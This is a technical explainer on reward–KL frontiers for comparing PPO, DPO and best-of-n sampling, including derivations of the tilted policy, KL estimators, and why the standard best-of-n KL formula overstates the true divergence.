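# Reward–KL frontiers for comparing PPO, DPO and best-of-n sampling

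## What a reward–KL frontier shows and how it is measured

A reward–KL frontier is a curve that researchers use to compare methods of steering a language model toward human preferences. It plots reward, a score for how good the model's responses are, on the vertical axis against Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from that of the starting model. Reward alone is a poor basis for comparison because a method can usually gain more of it by moving further from the starting model. A method whose curve lies above another's gets more reward at the same KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observe in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that researchers customarily compare alignment techniques using such trade-off curves.

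### The reference policy, the reward model and three methods

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a model that defines such a distribution over responses is called a policy. The reference policy is the model before preference optimization begins. It has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on prompts paired with good responses.

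The reward usually comes from a second network, the reward model. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the network learns to predict these choices by giving each response a number, its reward. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. People would then prefer a response whose reward is one point higher 73% of the time, and one whose reward is two points higher 88% of the time.

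Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a model on its own samples. In each round, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The training program then subtracts a penalty from each score for drift from the reference policy. Another network, the value function, predicts the score, and the update makes responses that beat the prediction more likely and the others less likely. PPO makes these updates through a clipped objective, which the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) credits with keeping them stable. Once an update has changed a token's probability by a set proportion, changing it further no longer improves the objective. This clipping restrains how far the policy moves from the previous round's policy, but only the penalty restrains its total drift from the reference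 policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simple classification loss on preference pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

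Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights. The system draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. With n = 1, this is the reference policy itself. On every query, the user waits for n responses but sees only one. For larger n, high-reward responses are more common among the returned responses than among the reference policy's, so best-of-n is also a policy, with its own KL divergence from the reference.

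### KL and its direction

For a given prompt, the KL of an optimized policy π from the reference policy π_ref is

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Put in words, KL is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over responses drawn from the optimized policy. Experimenters then average it over a set of prompts.

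Suppose that for some prompt the reference policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a better answer 10% of the time, and that after optimization the two answers are equally likely. The KL of the optimized policy from the reference is 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.37. If the optimized policy always gives the better answer, its KL from the reference is log 10, or 2.30 nats, while the swapped version is infinite because the reference still produces an answer that the optimized policy never gives.

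The plots use KL(π || π_ref), often called reverse KL. As Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it heavily penalizes a policy for putting probability where the reference puts almost none. If a policy gives half its probability to a string that the reference would write once in a million tries, that string alone adds 6.6 nats. The penalty for dropping responses the reference produces is much smaller, at log 2, or 0.69 nats, for dropping responses that make up half of the reference's probability.

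Researchers want KL low for two reasons. First, the reward model was trained on a limited range of text, mostly similar to what the reference policy writes. Its scores are less reliable on other kinds of text, so a policy that moves far from the reference can earn reward for responses that nobody would like. Second, the reference policy has abilities worth keeping, and Beirami and colleagues treat a small KL as a sign that these abilities largely remain.

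Some evidence supports that second reason, but its strength varies. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned models on new tasks by reinforcement learning and by supervised training, then measured how much performance the models lost on old tasks. In a small image-classification experiment, a quadratic function of KL explained nearly all of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), regardless of training method. For language models with 3 billion parameters, R² was 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and some cases where a larger KL did not bring more forgetting. Both papers measured KL in the opposite direction from the one on the horizontal axis of a reward–KL plot, so neither tests that quantity directly. Their measure, KL(π_ref || π), grows without limit when a policy abandons old responses.

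KL is also used to gauge optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a method has selected for reward, though researchers dispute whether it measures this.

### The objective and the tilted policy

Most preference-optimization methods aim, at least in theory, at the same target. They seek the policy that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π || π_ref),

where E[r(y)] is the policy's average reward and β > 0 is a constant. β acts as a price: it states how much reward a nat of KL must bring in to be worth spending.

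This problem has an exact solution, the tilted policy:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

It takes the reference policy, multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Lambert's derivation rests on a rearrangement. For any policy π, the objective equals

β · log Z − β · KL(π || π_β).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π is the tilted policy and negative otherwise, so the tilted policy maximizes the objective. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by β times its KL from the tilted policy.

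In the example with two answers, suppose the plain answer has reward 0 and the better one has reward 1. With β = 0.455, exp(1/β) is 9, so tilting multiplies the better answer's weight by 9, from 0.1 to 0.9. The plain answer's weight stays at 0.9, which gives the even split described above and raises the average reward from 0.1 to 0.5.

Nobody can sample directly from the tilted policy of a real language model at reasonable cost, because Z is a sum over every possible response. PPO approaches the tilted policy by gradient steps. DPO turns the equation round. Solved for the reward, it reads

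r(y) = β · log( π_β(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z,

and in a comparison between two responses to the same prompt the unknown Z cancels. The Bradley–Terry probability of a human choice then depends on nothing but the policy and the reference, and a policy can learn from preference pairs by making the recorded choices likely. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ the DPO loss is

−log s( β·log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β·log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] ),

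with s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). With unlimited data, preferences that truly follow the Bradley–Terry model and perfect training, DPO would arrive at the tilted policy. Real runs stop somewhere else. Their β does not reveal their KL, which the experimenter has to measure afterwards.

### Why the slope of the best frontier is β

Each possible policy is a point on the plot, with its KL, K, on the horizontal axis and its average reward, R, on the vertical. The upper edge of these points is the best frontier that any method could reach. For a given β, the tilted policy maximizes R − βK. Points with the same value of R − βK lie on a straight line of slope β, and a higher value means a higher line. The tilted policy therefore lies on the highest such line that still touches the set of points. This line is tangent to the upper edge at the tilted policy, so the slope of the frontier there equals β.

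The two-answer example shows this. Raising the better answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.01 to the reward and 0.022 nats to the KL, or about 0.45 reward per nat.

The frontier is also concave, because choosing between two policies with a fair coin flip yields a policy with exactly their average reward and at most their average KL. As β falls from very large values toward zero, the tilted policy moves along the frontier toward higher KL, and each additional nat adds less reward than the one before. With many prompts, using the same β for all of them equalizes the reward gained from the last nat on each prompt, which is the best way to divide a fixed total KL among them.

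### The Gaussian case

The frontier has a simple formula when the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The density of a reward value r is proportional to exp(−(r − μ)²/(2σ²)). Tilting multiplies this density by exp(r/β), and completing the square gives another bell curve of the same width, centred at μ + σ²/β, so the mean reward rises by σ²/β.

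For two bell curves of equal width, KL is the squared distance between the centres divided by 2σ². Here that is (σ²/β)²/(2σ²) = σ²/(2β²). This is also the KL over whole responses, because tilting reweights responses only according to their reward. Eliminating β from the two expressions gives the frontier:

gain = σ · √(2·KL).

The frontier's slope is σ/√(2·KL), which is again β. Doubling the gain quadruples the KL. With σ = 1, gains of 1, 2 and 4 require KLs of 0.5, 2 and 8 nats. The frontier is a straight line when gain is plotted against √KL.

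Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended this square-root law to an upper bound, proving that the gain can grow no faster than the order of √KL whenever rewards under the reference have sub-Gaussian tails, which roughly means tails that thin out at least as fast as those of some bell curve. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact expression that holds whatever the shape of the reward distribution. The tilted policy's gain equals β times the sum of the KLs in both directions, which is known as the Jeffreys divergence. In the Gaussian case, the KL in each direction is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ²/β, as expected. In the two-answer example, the gain is 0.455 × (0.51 + 0.37) = 0.40, which matches the rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

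Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their result disproves the √KL scaling. The scaling does fail as a general law, but it remains exact for Gaussian rewards. In the two-answer example, where the reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, the Gaussian formula gives a gain of 0.30 at 0.51 nats, while the tilted policy gains 0.40. The frontier in that example also stops at 2.30 nats, since no policy can do better than always giving the better answer.

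### Drawing a frontier from experiments

Each method has a setting that moves it along the KL axis. For PPO it is β, or a target KL if the penalty is adjusted during training to keep the KL near a target. DPO has its own β, and best-of-n has n. For any trained method, the number of training steps also works, because a policy usually drifts further from the reference as training goes on. The experimenter runs the method at several settings, saves checkpoints along the way, generates answers from each checkpoint to a fixed set of test prompts, and plots each checkpoint's average reward against its average KL.

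The 2023 sweep by Rafailov and colleagues, for example, took 22 training runs. These included PPO with target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and runs of the other methods in the comparison. They scored the policy on test prompts every 100 steps until each run converged.

The experimenter discards any point if another point of the same method has at least as much reward at no greater KL. The remaining points form the upper envelope of the scatter, which is the method's empirical frontier.

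A checkpoint from the middle of a run does not solve the objective for any particular β, so a curve through the checkpoints of one run can differ from a curve through the finished runs of a β sweep, even for the same algorithm. The envelope is also a maximum over noisy measurements, so adding runs can raise it but never lower it. If one method gets 40 runs and another gets 4, part of the gap between their envelopes comes from the difference in effort. Unequal tuning can also contribute to the gap. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who found PPO sensitive to its settings, searched extensively and plotted the checkpoints of the best run.

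The best possible frontier can be estimated without training, because the tilted policy is a reweighting of the reference policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues draw many responses per prompt from the reference policy, score them, and weight each by exp(reward/β). The weighted average reward minus the plain average estimates the gain at that β. The weighted average reward divided by β, minus the logarithm of the average weight, estimates the KL. They traced the whole curve by repeating the calculation for values of β from 0.01 to 10. They used 10,000 responses per prompt and report that about 1,000 would have been enough, with slower convergence at small β. Convergence is slower there because a reweighting of m samples cannot give a KL estimate above log m, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 9.2 for 10,000. Near those values, the estimated frontier depends more on the sample than on the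 model.

### What the vertical axis can mean

A plot of reward against KL can carry any of three quantities on its vertical axis, and they can rank methods differently.

The proxy reward is the learned score that the method optimizes. It is easy to compute and shows how well the method optimizes its objective, but not whether people would like the responses. The gold reward is a score that the experimenter treats as the truth and that the method does not have direct access to. In controlled experiments it often comes from another model. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, used a sentiment classifier as the gold reward and to label the preference pairs that the methods learned from.

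Overoptimization occurs when further optimizing the proxy reward lowers the gold reward. The curve keeps rising on a proxy plot but peaks and then falls on a gold plot. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does score better on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks the goal. He cites a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, a policy's gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

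This gets worse at high KL because the tilted policy amplifies the proxy's errors exponentially. If the proxy overrates a response by one point, tilting multiplies that response's weight by an extra factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the resulting loss of gold reward, which depends on the error through the same kind of exponential.

Both rewards lack a natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no predicted preference, so the useful quantity is the gain over the reference policy. The units also depend on the reward model, so frontier heights from papers that use different reward models are not comparable.

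Win rate avoids these problems of scale. It is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to that of a stated baseline, such as the reference policy or a human-written text. Win rate cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten even if the reward is still rising quickly. A narrow win also counts as much as a wide one. Win rate depends on the judge too. In a study of summaries by Rafailov and colleagues, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time under a simple prompt, which would have put PPO ahead, and 54% under a prompt that also asked which summary was more concise.

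### Estimating the KL of a trained policy

Experimenters can't compute the KL between two language models exactly, because its definition sums over every possible string, so they estimate it. They sample responses from the optimized policy, compute each response's log-probability under both models, and average the differences, which are log-ratios. Because a language model generates text token by token, a response's log-probability and log-ratio are both sums over its tokens.

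Some software reports KL as an average per token, while other software reports the sum over the response. An average of 0.05 nats per token over a 200-token response is a sum of 10 nats. The objective and the formulas above use the sum. Because the sum grows with length, a policy that learns to write longer answers moves to the right on the plot even if its average KL per token stays the same.

The plain log-ratio is correct on average, but any single value may be far off, and many are negative although KL never is. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared it with two alternatives on pairs of normal distributions whose true KL he knew. The table gives each estimator's bias and standard deviation for a single sample, as multiples of the true KL. In the table, ρ is the ratio π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled response.

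| Estimator | Formula | Bias at KL 0.005 | Standard deviation at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Standard deviation at KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log ρ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | ½ (log ρ)² | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | ρ − 1 − log ρ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

The third estimator, k3, adds ρ − 1 to the plain log-ratio, k1. This term averages zero, so it introduces no bias, and it tends to be high when the log-ratio is low, so the errors partly cancel. At a KL of 0.005 nats, reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At 0.5 nats, it takes about 400 and 290.

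Frontier plots often extend to 5 or 10 nats, where k3 can be inaccurate. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained GPT-2 with DPO to write positive film reviews, then sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, the plain log-ratio gave a KL of 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 goes wrong because ρ becomes huge on responses that are likely under the reference model but that the trained policy almost never writes. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability. Its size would also fit a simpler explanation, that 4,000 samples miss many of those rare responses, so ρ averages about 0.5 instead of 1. These figures may not apply to training libraries, which commonly sum token-level estimates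 and so avoid multiplying ratios along the whole response.

Their own estimator uses the probabilities that both models already compute for every token in the vocabulary at each position in a sampled response. It calculates the exact KL between each pair of next-token distributions and sums the results, whereas the plain estimator uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Statisticians call this technique Rao–Blackwellization. The estimator is unbiased, is never negative, and never has higher variance than the plain log-ratio. In the same test, it gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11.

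The choice of estimator also matters during training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain estimator and 18 with theirs, at β between 0.01 and 0.1, using an otherwise identical reinforcement learning algorithm. Models trained with the new estimator accounted for 76% of the points on the joint frontier and 95% of those below 5 nats. A gap between two published frontiers may therefore be partly due to an implementation detail that is not clear from the methods' names.

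A KL estimator that is right on average can also give the wrong gradient in training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to apply the KL penalty: subtracting it from the reward, or adding it to the loss that the software differentiates. With k1 in the reward, the gradient is correct on average for training on fresh samples. With k1 in the loss, the gradient averages zero, so the penalty does not systematically keep the policy close to the reference model. With k3, the gradient is biased in both places, though training with k3 in the loss was stable, and GRPO, a popular relative of PPO, uses this form. The same β can therefore have different effects in two programs, which is a good reason to plot measured KL instead of β.

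Experimenters use this kind of sampling to estimate the KL of PPO and DPO policies, which sets their horizontal positions on the plot. They usually don't use it for best-of-n, because the probability that best-of-n returns a given response depends on how the rewards of all other responses are distributed, so the log-ratio is not directly available. Instead, they have commonly used the analytic formula log n − (n−1)/n, which Beirami and colleagues showed to be an upper bound on the true KL. A typical plot therefore compares trained policies, whose KL has sampling error, with best-of-n points, whose KL has no sampling error but may be too high, placing them too far to the right.

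## The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling: the formula and why it is an upper bound

Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the rewards, so doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them would not change which response it returns. This is why we can calculate the KL of best-of-n from n alone, as long as no single response is very likely. Language models sometimes do make a single response very likely, and the calculation then gives a KL that is too high.

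### Deriving the formula

The rank u of a response is the probability that a fresh response from the reference policy has a lower reward. A response with a higher reward than 90% of the reference policy's responses has rank 0.9. We assume for now that no two responses have the same reward, and that each response has such a small probability under the reference policy that u can take practically any value between 0 and 1. The rank of a random response from the reference policy is then uniform between 0 and 1, so a tenth of responses have a rank above 0.9.

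Best-of-n draws n of these ranks and keeps the highest. The highest is at or below u only if all n are, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winning rank:

n · u^(n−1).

The density is 1 everywhere under the reference policy, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with rank u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states this ratio as a lemma. With n = 4, the factor is 4 for the very best responses, 0.5 for a median response and close to zero for the worst.

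KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du = log n + (n−1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du.

Integration by parts turns the last integral into [uⁿ·log u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du. The first part is zero at both ends and the second is 1/n, so the integral equals −1/n. The result is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The leading term, log n, is exactly the KL of a policy that returns a random response from the top 1/n of the reference policy's output, since that policy multiplies the probability of each of those responses by n. Best-of-n is less selective, because for large n all n samples miss the top 1/n about 37% of the time. The second term is the resulting reduction in KL, which approaches one nat as n grows.

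| n | log n | KL by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 3.86 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

Once n is large, doubling it adds about 0.69 nats to the KL given by the formula, and each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. Best-of-n therefore needs few samples at the low-KL end of a reward–KL plot and very many at the high-KL end.

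The same density gives the KL in the opposite direction, from best-of-n to the reference policy, which Mroueh lists as n − 1 − log n. It grows far faster, reaching 12.2 nats at n = 16 and 122 at n = 128. It is this large because half of the reference policy's responses have below-median reward, while best-of-128 returns such a response only if all 128 samples are below the median.

### How the formula came into use

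Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the formula, without a derivation, in a footnote to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, their study of training language models to summarize Reddit posts. They used it to calculate KLs of 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.9 for n = 128 and 5.2 for n = 512 for their best-of-n policies. The KLs of their PPO policies ranged from 1.8 nats with the strongest KL penalty to 19.0 with the weakest. At the same average reward, human labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy was farther from the reference policy.

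In *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post for OpenAI, Hilton and Gao (2022) called the formula exact as long as the distribution "has no point masses". A point mass is a single outcome with a probability above zero, and every response that a language model can write is one. The formula is therefore never exact for a language model, though it can be very close when each response is rare. Beirami and colleagues describe the assumption as implicit in Hilton and Gao's derivation, but Hilton and Gao do state it in the post. They do not discuss how far off the formula might be for a language model.

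Hilton and Gao also described an efficient way to estimate the vertical coordinate of a best-of-n point. They draw one larger batch of N responses and average the winners' gold rewards over every subset of size n, instead of running best-of-n many times. The response with the k-th lowest proxy reward in the batch wins in as many subsets as there are ways to choose the other n − 1 members from the k − 1 responses below it. With N = 4 and n = 2, the four responses win 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the six subsets, so their gold rewards get weights of 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The same batch works for every n up to N, so together with the formula it gives a whole best-of-n curve.

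The formula then became standard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in an experiment with a known gold reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) treated it as the definition of KL for best-of-n in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They went up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computation on A100 GPUs. They also warned that their KL scales for PPO and best-of-n differed, because the algorithms were different and they calculated KL differently for each.

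### Where language models depart from the derivation

A response with probability 0.2 does not have a single rank. It takes up a whole stretch of the scale from 0 to 1, for example from 0.5 to 0.7 if responses with half of the probability have lower rewards. In general, a response takes up the stretch from a to b, where a is the total probability of the responses with lower rewards and b − a is the response's own probability. Best-of-n returns it when the highest of n uniform ranks falls in that stretch, so its exact probability is

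π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = bⁿ − aⁿ.

Within the stretch from a to b, the density n·u^(n−1) rises, so the winning rank is more likely to be near b than near a. The formula includes this slope in the KL, even though it has no effect on the distribution of responses, because every rank between a and b corresponds to the same text.

Beirami and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in January 2024 and presented it at the ICML conference in 2025, demonstrated the problem with the smallest possible case. A model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one answer has a higher reward. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n samples are the worse answer, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. For n = 2 this is 0.25, so the true KL is

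0.75 · log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · log(0.25/0.5) = 0.13 nats,

where the formula gives 0.19. The discrepancy grows with n.

| n | Probability of the better answer | True KL (nats) | KL by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.99998 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | almost exactly 1 | 0.69 | 5.91 |

By n = 16 the policy almost always gives the better answer, so more samples barely change it. Its KL stays just under log 2 (0.69 nats) for every larger n, while the formula grows without limit.

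### Why the formula is an upper bound

The error can go only one way. Beirami and colleagues proved that for every prompt and every n,

KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾ || π_ref) ≤ log n − (n−1)/n.

The same inequality holds for an average over prompts, since it holds for each of them.

Their proof goes through the responses one at a time. For a response that takes up the stretch from a to b, they compare its term in the true KL with the part of the integral that lies between a and b. The integral is larger by

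(bⁿ − aⁿ) · KL(winning rank within the stretch || uniform rank within the stretch).

This is the probability that best-of-n returns the response, multiplied by a KL. Neither factor can be negative. Summing over all responses shows that the full integral, which equals the formula, is the true KL plus these extra terms.

With two equally likely answers and n = 2, the worse answer occupies the lower half of the rank scale and the better answer the upper half. Within the lower half, the winning rank has a KL of 0.193 nats from uniform. Best-of-2 returns the worse answer a quarter of the time, so this half contributes 0.048 nats. Within the upper half, the density is flatter and the KL is only 0.019 nats. Best-of-2 returns the better answer three quarters of the time, so this half contributes 0.014 nats. The sum is 0.062 nats, which is the difference between the formula's 0.193 and the true KL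 of 0.131.

Mroueh derived the same inequality from the data-processing inequality, which says that applying the same procedure to samples from two distributions can't increase the KL between them. For example, recording only whether a die roll is odd or even can hide the difference between a fair die and a loaded one but can't add to it. Here the two distributions are those of the winning rank and a uniform rank, whose KL is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. The procedure replaces each rank with the response that occupies it. Many ranks can map to the same response, which loses information, so the KL can only fall or stay the same. Mroueh starts from exponential random variables instead of uniform ranks, but these are the same ranks on a stretched scale, and stretching does not affect KL.

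This argument also shows that the formula is exact if each rank can be recovered from the response, which requires rewards that vary continuously and a different reward for every response. The argument also makes the theorem more general. Beirami and colleagues assumed a finite number of possible responses, all with different rewards, while Mroueh assumed only that both policies choose in the same random way among responses with equal reward.

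A similar bound exists for blockwise best-of-n, which draws n continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the best and repeats from there. Beirami and colleagues showed that its KL is at most the formula's value multiplied by the average number of blocks. For 200-token responses written in blocks of 20 with n = 4, the KL is at most 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 nats. Ordinary best-of-n has the same bound when n is about 1,600.

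Soft best-of-n picks one of the n samples at random, with weights proportional to exp(λ·reward). It matches the reference policy at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. For rewards between 0 and R, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds its KL by log( n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−λR)) ), the logarithm of the largest factor by which the selection can raise any response's probability. This bound is correctly zero at λ = 0, but for large λ it approaches log n, which is looser than the original formula by almost a nat.

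### How far off the formula can be

Beirami and colleagues bounded the gap between the formula and the true KL from both sides. The gap is at most

2n(n−1) · Σ π_ref(y)².

The sum is the probability that two independent samples from the reference policy are identical. Since n samples contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, the bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs. It makes precise the formula's assumption that no response is likely to come up twice. To guarantee an error below 0.01 nats, the chance that two samples are identical has to be less than 1 in 48,000 at n = 16 and less than 1 in 200 million at n = 1,000.

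The gap has a lower bound that depends on ε, the reference policy's probability of the highest-reward response. Once n is large enough that best-of-n nearly always finds this response, the gap is at least about log(nε) − (n−1)/n, which grows without limit as n increases. In the example with two answers, where ε = 0.5, this bound is 1.14 nats at n = 16, which matches the actual gap to two decimals.

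The upper bound on the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence can be far too high because it treats all repeated responses alike, while in practice only those near the top of the reward ranking matter. Suppose that a model gives one response half of the time and otherwise picks from a huge number of rare ones. If the common response has the lowest reward, best-of-16 almost never returns it, and the gap is about 0.00003 nats. If it has the highest reward, the gap is 1.14 nats. The upper bound on the gap is 120 nats in both cases.

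In numerical tests on models with 10 to 10,000 equally likely responses, Beirami and colleagues found that the true KL follows the formula until n is close to the number of responses and then levels off. With 10,000 responses and n = 10,000, an exact calculation puts the formula only 0.04 nats above the true KL, even though 37% of the samples are repeats. At n = 100,000 the difference is 1.30 nats. A better rule than "no repeats" is therefore to multiply n by the reference probability of the response that best-of-n returns. The formula is accurate when this product is far below 1 and badly wrong when it is far above 1.

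Beirami and colleagues also tested the formula on a real model, the instruction-tuned version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using four prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. Two of the prompts, including one that asks for the capital of France, leave little room for variation, and for these the formula was already loose at n of about 20. The other two ask for three tips for staying healthy and a description of what a motherboard does, which a model can word in many ways.

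These tests show that the failure happens in practice, but not how often. The researchers say they cherry-picked the prompts. The main test also used the worst case for the formula, because each response's reward was its log-probability under the model, which makes the most likely response the best one. A second test rewarded short responses and showed similar trends, but short responses also tend to be likely. A learned reward model will often give the highest reward to a response that the reference policy rarely generates, and the formula then holds up to much larger n.

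Response length gives a rough idea of when the formula may noticeably overstate the KL divergence. A winning response of T tokens has probability 1/n when the average probability of its tokens (strictly, the geometric mean) is n^(−1/T). For a five-token answer and n = 20, this is 55%, which is easy to reach on a factual question. For a 35-token summary and n = 512, it is 84%, which is high for free text. For a 200-token answer and n = 1,000, it is 97%.

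### A better estimate from the returned response

Because the exact KL of best-of-n is out of reach for most real prompts, Beirami and colleagues proposed an estimator that needs only the reference policy's probability of the response that best-of-n returned. The language model can supply this number as a by-product of writing the response. If the probability is ε, the estimate is

(1−ε)ⁿ · [ log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) · log( (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)/ε ).

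The expression assumes that the returned response is the best one possible. It merges the ranks from 1 − ε to 1 into a single response and leaves lower ranks as finely divided as in the original derivation. When ε is tiny, the estimate equals the formula. When n is much larger than 1/ε, the estimate approaches log(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always gives this response. The estimate always lies between zero and the formula's value.

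With two equally likely answers, the estimate is 0.18 nats at n = 2, 0.50 at n = 4 and 0.69 at n = 16, compared with true values of 0.13, 0.46 and 0.69. The remaining error at small n arises because the estimator still treats the worse answer as if it were split into many unlikely answers.

A single estimate can be far off. In one of the researchers' constructed examples, the best of five responses has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 1,000, best-of-n finds the rare response about one time in ten. When it does, the estimate is 5.91 nats; otherwise it is 1.39. The average is 1.82, which matches the true KL to two decimals, while the formula gives 5.91. An experimenter would need many runs, or many prompts, to get close to that average.

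The estimator's expression is a proven upper bound on the true KL if ε is the probability of the response with the highest possible reward. The experimenter doesn't know that probability, so has to use the probability of the returned response instead. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average estimate is still an upper bound, and tens of thousands of randomly generated tests support this, but they have not proved it.

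### Pass/fail rewards

The estimator also does not help when many different responses have the same reward. The most common case is a reward of 0 or 1, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. There may be millions of correct solutions, each extremely unlikely, and the estimator then gives nearly the same value as the formula, though the true KL can be much lower.

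Suppose that a response from the reference policy passes with probability p, and that the system breaks ties at random. Returning the first sample that passes has the same effect, because the samples are independent and their order carries no information. Best-of-n fails only if all n samples fail, which has probability q = (1−p)ⁿ. Among the passing responses, best-of-n has no preference, so it multiplies all of their probabilities by the same factor, (1−q)/p. It multiplies the probabilities of all failing responses by q/(1−p). The KL is the average logarithm of these factors:

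KL = (1−q) · log( (1−q)/p ) + q · log( q/(1−p) ).

The second term is never positive, because q is at most 1 − p. The first is at most log(1/p), because 1 − q is at most 1. So, whatever n is,

KL ≤ log(1/p).

As n grows, q goes to zero and the KL approaches this limit. In the limit, best-of-n returns a random passing response, so extra samples can't improve the result. The table compares the true KL with the formula for four pass rates.

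| Pass rate p | True KL at n = 4 | True KL at n = 16 | True KL at n = 128 | Limit log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.42 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 2.75 | 4.61 |
| Formula, for any p | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.86 | none |

The row for p = 0.5 repeats the values for two equally likely answers, because only the split between passing and failing matters. On hard problems, the formula overestimates the divergence for a different reason. With a pass rate of 1% and n = 4, all four samples usually fail, and the system returns one of them at random, just as the reference policy would. The formula still gives 0.64 nats, because it is derived for the case where the four responses can be ranked and the system returns the best.

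Mroueh proved the theorem for tied rewards, whereas Beirami and colleagues assumed that all rewards differ. They do obtain log(1/p), but as the exact KL of a different method, rewind-and-repeat, which keeps sampling until a response reaches a set reward. Here p is the probability that a sample reaches that reward. They also give an unbiased estimate of this KL. If the first success comes on attempt M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), or zero if M = 1. A first success on the fourth attempt gives 1.83 nats. With a pass/fail reward, the average of these estimates over repeated runs approximates the value at which the KL of best-of-n levels off as n grows.

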